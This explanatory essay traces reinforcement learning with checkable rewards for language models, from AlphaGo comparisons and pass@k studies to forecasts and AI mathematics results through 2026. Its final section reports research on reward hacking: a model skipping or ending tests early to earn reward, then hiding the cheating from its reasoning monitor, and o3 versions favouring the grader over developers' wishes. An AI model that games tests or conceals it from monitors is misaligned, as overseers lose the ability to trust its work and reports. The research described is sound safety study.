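An invented example shows how a model that is worse at k = 1 can be better at k = 256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average at k = 1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but its average at k = 256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

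Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems involving images, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 problems it had not seen:

| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
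| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems when each model had 256 attempts. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Some correct AIME answers could be lucky guesses. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems. Luck is a less likely explanation for the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

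Yue and colleagues contrast their models with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and kept improving. They think that a language model needs guidance from its base model because there are far too many possible answers to explore, but that this guidance also keeps it close to what it already knows. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve, presumably because the solutions contained something new to it.

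The original AlphaGo is a closer comparison. Its self-play network showed a similar narrowing, which made it less useful than the imitation network for suggesting moves to the search. Move 37 also shows a limit of pass@k as a test of originality. The imitation network gave that move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 samples would have had about a 63% chance of including it. By this measure the move was already within the network's ability, and AlphaGo added a way to recognise that it was good. Someone using a language model without an answer key has the same difficulty recognising a good answer, so one reliable answer is worth more to them than 256 answers that include a correct one.

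The sceptical result also came from fairly short training. The run in the table lasted 450 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. In *ProRL* (May 2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved, however many attempts the original was given. The gains were largest where the original was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k at large k stagnated or fell, consistent with Yue and colleagues' result.

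Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue offered a way to reconcile these findings in December 2025. They trained small models on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had already seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training can take a model beyond its base if the problems come in a suitable order. This is plausible because, under the training rule, a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails but can learn from an easier one that brings the harder one within reach. So RLVR can probably add ability, though the short runs common in early 2025 mostly made existing ability more reliable.

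### AI 2027

Meanwhile, forecasters had given AlphaGo's method a larger role in their predictions. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within a few years. In the scenario, an important advance in March 2027 is a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model, by letting it think for longer or running many copies together. The developer then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the new model.

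Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite AlphaGo as an earlier success of this approach, which most closely resembles the way AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. In their scenario, the approach helps produce Agent-3, a cheap and fast system that programs better than any person. The developer runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and does AI research about four times as fast as it would without AI help.

The scenario also addresses Karpathy's problem of the missing reward. Early versions of the method work only on tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and coding. By 2027 the models judge less clear-cut work well enough that developers can use the method for many other tasks. This was the least supported part of the argument in early 2025, when DeepSeek could train against its reward models for only a few hundred updates. The judges in the scenario, however, are much more capable models.

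## Doubts, revisions and superhuman results, mid-2025 to December 2026

By August 2025 the leading laboratories were relying heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and Karpathy wrote on X that he was "bearish" on it in the long run. He called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to exploit, and considered them a poor way to teach intellectual problem solving, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*. Six months earlier he had said such training could continue indefinitely. He still expected laboratories to do much more of it and preferred it to training on human answers, but he thought people learn in far more efficient ways that nobody had yet "properly invented and scaled".

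### One reward for a whole answer

Karpathy explained the complaint that October in *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He used the phrase "sucking supervision through a straw" to describe how a single result at the end, as in DeepSeek's training rule, makes every token of a right answer more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before finding the solution.

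If three attempts in 100 succeed, each yes-or-no result carries only about 0.2 bits of information on average, however long the attempt is. A worked solution gives the model something to learn from at every token.

AlphaGo's self-play network had the same flaw. AlphaGo Zero largely avoided it because its search produced a separate target for each move. Language models trained like R1-Zero have no such targets, so in this respect they are closer to AlphaGo.

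The objection is mostly about inefficiency, since enough repetitions do separate the useful steps from the detours. It matters most for long tasks, where an agent may take thousands of actions before it gets a result.

One remedy is to score each step, but this requires judging unfinished solutions, and laboratories were using language models for that. Karpathy described a training run on mathematics problems in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated 100% correct. He had described the same weakness in RLHF, and he thought developers could train against such a judge for 10 or 20 updates but not for 100.

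Karpathy pointed out that people review a solution afterwards and decide which parts of it worked. He had seen early papers that tried to give models a similar ability, but found none of them convincing at scale. Training a model on its own reflections is also difficult because they vary so little. As an example of this lack of variety, he said that ChatGPT has only about three jokes.

Karpathy nevertheless ranked reinforcement learning well above imitation. Reinforcement learning can improve a model on problems for which no expert has written a solution, and it can find solutions that no person would. So he still held to the AlphaGo argument, though he now thought language models needed perhaps three to five more advances in how they learn.

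He put artificial general intelligence about a decade away, and credit assignment was only part of the reason. Models couldn't retain what someone taught them on the job, and they used computers badly. The figure was an intuition from some 15 years of watching predictions in the field. His recent experience with coding agents had also lengthened his estimate. The agents had been little help with nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, because they kept trying to replace his unusual design with a standard one.

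### Checkable and commercially valuable

That judgement of coding agents was soon out of date. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The next month he set an agent to work on nanochat, the project on which he had earlier found agents disappointing. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments unsupervised over two days and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. These experiments suit an agent well because each one ends in a measurement.

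Karpathy had meanwhile been developing an explanation for why models were so good at some things and so bad at others. In a November 2025 post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he listed three conditions for practice. A model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each. In April 2026 he added a commercial condition. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which includes an edited transcript of a public conversation, attributes the uneven abilities to "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" Laboratories build more practice tasks for coding because businesses pay for it. The same model might restructure a program of 100,000 lines but advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, missing that the car has to be there to be washed.

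Karpathy's example of a laboratory caring about a field was chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and he attributed this to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data to the pretraining text, from which the base model learns. Pretraining is the first step, imitation, so a sudden gain in a checkable field needn't come from reinforcement learning. The second condition also makes the theory harder to test, because one can always attribute a weakness in a checkable field to the laboratories' lack of interest.

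Karpathy now thought that almost everything could be made checkable to some extent. For writing, he suggested using a council of language models as judges. He didn't say how this would prevent nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh" from getting high scores.

Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he went to the pretraining team to start a group that would use Claude, the company's model, to speed up pretraining research. Although he was a well-known advocate of step two, self-play, he was now working on pretraining, which belongs to step one, imitation.

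### Sutton's objection to imitation

Richard Sutton thought language models had the wrong foundation. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he had argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many researchers saw the success of ever larger language models as confirmation, but Sutton disagreed on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen when they act. He wanted a system that learns all the time from the consequences of its own actions, as an animal does.

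Karpathy (2025) summarised the interview and replied to it in *Animals vs Ghosts*. By his account, Sutton also rejected the compromise of using imitation as a head start for reinforcement learning. Sutton thought this would leave a lasting human bias, and he cited as precedent AlphaGo's defeat by a successor that had never seen a human game. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, holds a similar view and had made the case with Sutton in an essay that year, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

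The results in Go do support Sutton, since a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero, trained to imitate human games, stayed ahead of it for less than a day. Karpathy replied that Go is too simple and closed for its results to show much about the world, calling it "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". He also questioned the comparison with animals. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so, which it could never learn by twitching its muscles at random, because evolution has already supplied most of that ability. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", since we can't rerun evolution but can train models on the internet.

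The reply about Go is good because a language model can't start from random output as AlphaGo Zero did. But if Go is too simple to show that a system can do without imitation, it is also rather weak evidence that practice will make language models better than people.

The zebra example shows that a learner needs a good starting point, but not that human text provides one. Patel made a related objection in October. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to pass on mainly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He said pretraining supplies both knowledge and a way of learning, and that the knowledge may even hold models back because they come to rely on it. He wanted to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability. This position is much closer to Sutton's than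 Karpathy's essay suggests.

Sutton's alternative remains untested on language, since even R1-Zero began from a base model.

### Attempts that nobody can repeat

Patel raised a different difficulty in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asked why models had been so slow to learn to use a computer, even though it is easy to check whether, for example, an order went through. He argued that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times in parallel from an identical starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents a thousand copies of the same software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

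Developers can build replicas of websites with a lot of work, but nobody can build a replica of a lawsuit, an election or a new company. These take months or years, and no one can rerun them with one decision changed to see what difference it made.

Karpathy's conditions of the previous November already covered most of this, and Patel acknowledged that it was a known problem. In his essay, he argued that it matters so much because models learn so little from each repetition that they need thousands, while a learner as efficient as a person could manage with a few. He also acknowledged that computer use was slow for other reasons, such as an hour of video taking up about a million tokens.

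He discussed two remedies, and both have precedents in game-playing programs. In on-policy self-distillation, a model that has spent a long session on some job acts as teacher to a copy of itself that hasn't. Training reduces

Σ D( p(· | x, y_<t), p(· | c, x, y_<t) )

where x is the task, y_<t is what the student has written so far, c is the record of the session, and D measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are. The sum runs over all the tokens. AlphaGo Zero's network learned in a similar way from its own search, and here too there is a signal at every step instead of one at the end. Nobody has to supply a checkable reward. But the method passes on whatever the teacher concluded from the session, right or wrong.

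Patel called the second remedy "dreaming". The model would build its own simulation of a job and practise in it. He considered this much more speculative, because the world is much harder to simulate than Go.

### Patel changes his mind

Five months later Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

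Progress in mathematics had done most to persuade Patel. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel accepted the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields. He thought this mattered less for AI research than for mathematics, because mathematicians mainly want understanding, while AI laboratories mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, which they can test by experiment.

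Some evidence suggested that this had begun. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

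In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded later in November, Patel still maintained his earlier objection that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The new forecast doesn't seem to require models to have these abilities at the start. AI research happens on computers, where agents can repeat an experiment and measure the result, so models could become very good at it first and then discover how to learn everything else.

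How far that works depends partly on how grindable AI research is. Small experiments are easy to repeat, but no company can afford a thousand full-sized training runs. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) also questioned the last step. He argued that METR's measurement of the speed of AI research does not show whether automated researchers could master other fields, which may require data from outside the laboratory. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about language model training, expected models to become superhuman engineers within a few years without becoming "dramatically different in nature".

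In September, for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel had asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence hadn't transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines, suggested that models would continue to be held back by their weaker judgement and their inability to check their work. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, suggested that they might excel at everything people turn into a training environment but still do poorly elsewhere. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalised to some extent.

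### A counterexample in mathematics

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which preserve addition and scaling and never stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is invariant under an operator T if T sends every vector in the subspace to a vector in the same subspace. The whole space and the zero vector alone are always invariant, so mathematicians ask whether there are any others.

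With finitely many dimensions, at least two, and complex numbers, there is always one. Some nonzero vector v satisfies

Tv = λv

for some number λ, so T keeps every multiple of v on the same line. With infinitely many dimensions there may be no such vector. The shift

S(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = (0, x₁, x₂, …)

has none, for example, but it does have an invariant subspace, made up of all the sequences that begin with zero. The open question was whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary geometry, has a closed invariant subspace of this in-between kind. Per Enflo had found an operator without one in the 1970s, but on a more general type of space.

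Claude's paper shows that the answer is no for Hilbert space too, by constructing an operator T that has none. This means that for any nonzero starting vector x, combinations of

x, Tx, T²x, T³x, …

come as close as one likes to every vector in the space. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

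Karpathy's argument implied that models would surpass people first in fields with a reliable reward. Formal proof offers one, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Patel had observed that progress in mathematics was greater on tasks that involve a lot of checking, such as the search for counterexamples, and formal proof is also such a task.

It is much harder to say which part of the model's training produced the result. Little is public about how Anthropic trained it. Karpathy said in April that the leading laboratories train their models in "giant reinforcement learning environments", so reinforcement learning very probably contributed. But the base model had presumably also read decades of work on the problem, and long thinking or many parallel attempts may account for much of the rest. Checking the proof doesn't show which of these produced it. To separate them, someone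 would have to give the base model the same problem and just as many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues did with easier problems.

The checker also does not measure some things that mathematicians care about, such as a proof's length. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. A reward based only on correctness would have been the same for both versions.

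### Research judgement and the forecasters' record

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on work that is harder to check. It gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

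On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for plans to use models as judges where no automatic check exists, since such a judge would reward the wrong answers. Epoch's staff set a demanding standard on a small range of work, so the result doesn't show that models are useless at research. But it fits the pattern Karpathy described, in which models' judgement lags behind their skill at tasks that can be checked.

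Such weaknesses were a poor reason to expect slow progress overall. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

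Karpathy's argument would predict the fastest progress on benchmarks like FrontierMath, which have checkable answers. But the forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd estimated that it had reached $100 billion by July. Customers were evidently finding many uses for models whose judgement was still poor.

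### When the grader is not the goal

DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and rewarded it for winning. Apart from odd cases in the scoring rules, maximizing the reward and maximizing the chance of winning would have led to the same moves. With a language model, the reward can differ from what the developer wants. For example, a developer wants working software but rewards the model when the software passes some tests, and software that passes them can still be faulty.

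*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It found ways to end the program before all the tests had run, or to skip them, and so earned the reward without solving the problem. When the team also penalised it for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

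Developers can repair a faulty test once they notice it. A model that has learned to aim at the grader is harder to deal with, because as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model behaves exactly like one that has learned to do the job well. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter has to create a situation where the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. The later versions followed the grader more often. Since all the versions came from the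 same run, the extra reinforcement learning is the most likely cause. AlphaGo's developers never had to consider this tendency, though one run without safety training can't show how common it is in the models companies release.

Better graders would reduce the difference between what developers reward and what they want. Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF and heads the Alignment Research Center, expects better graders and fixes for individual reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that no current approach, on its own, had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.
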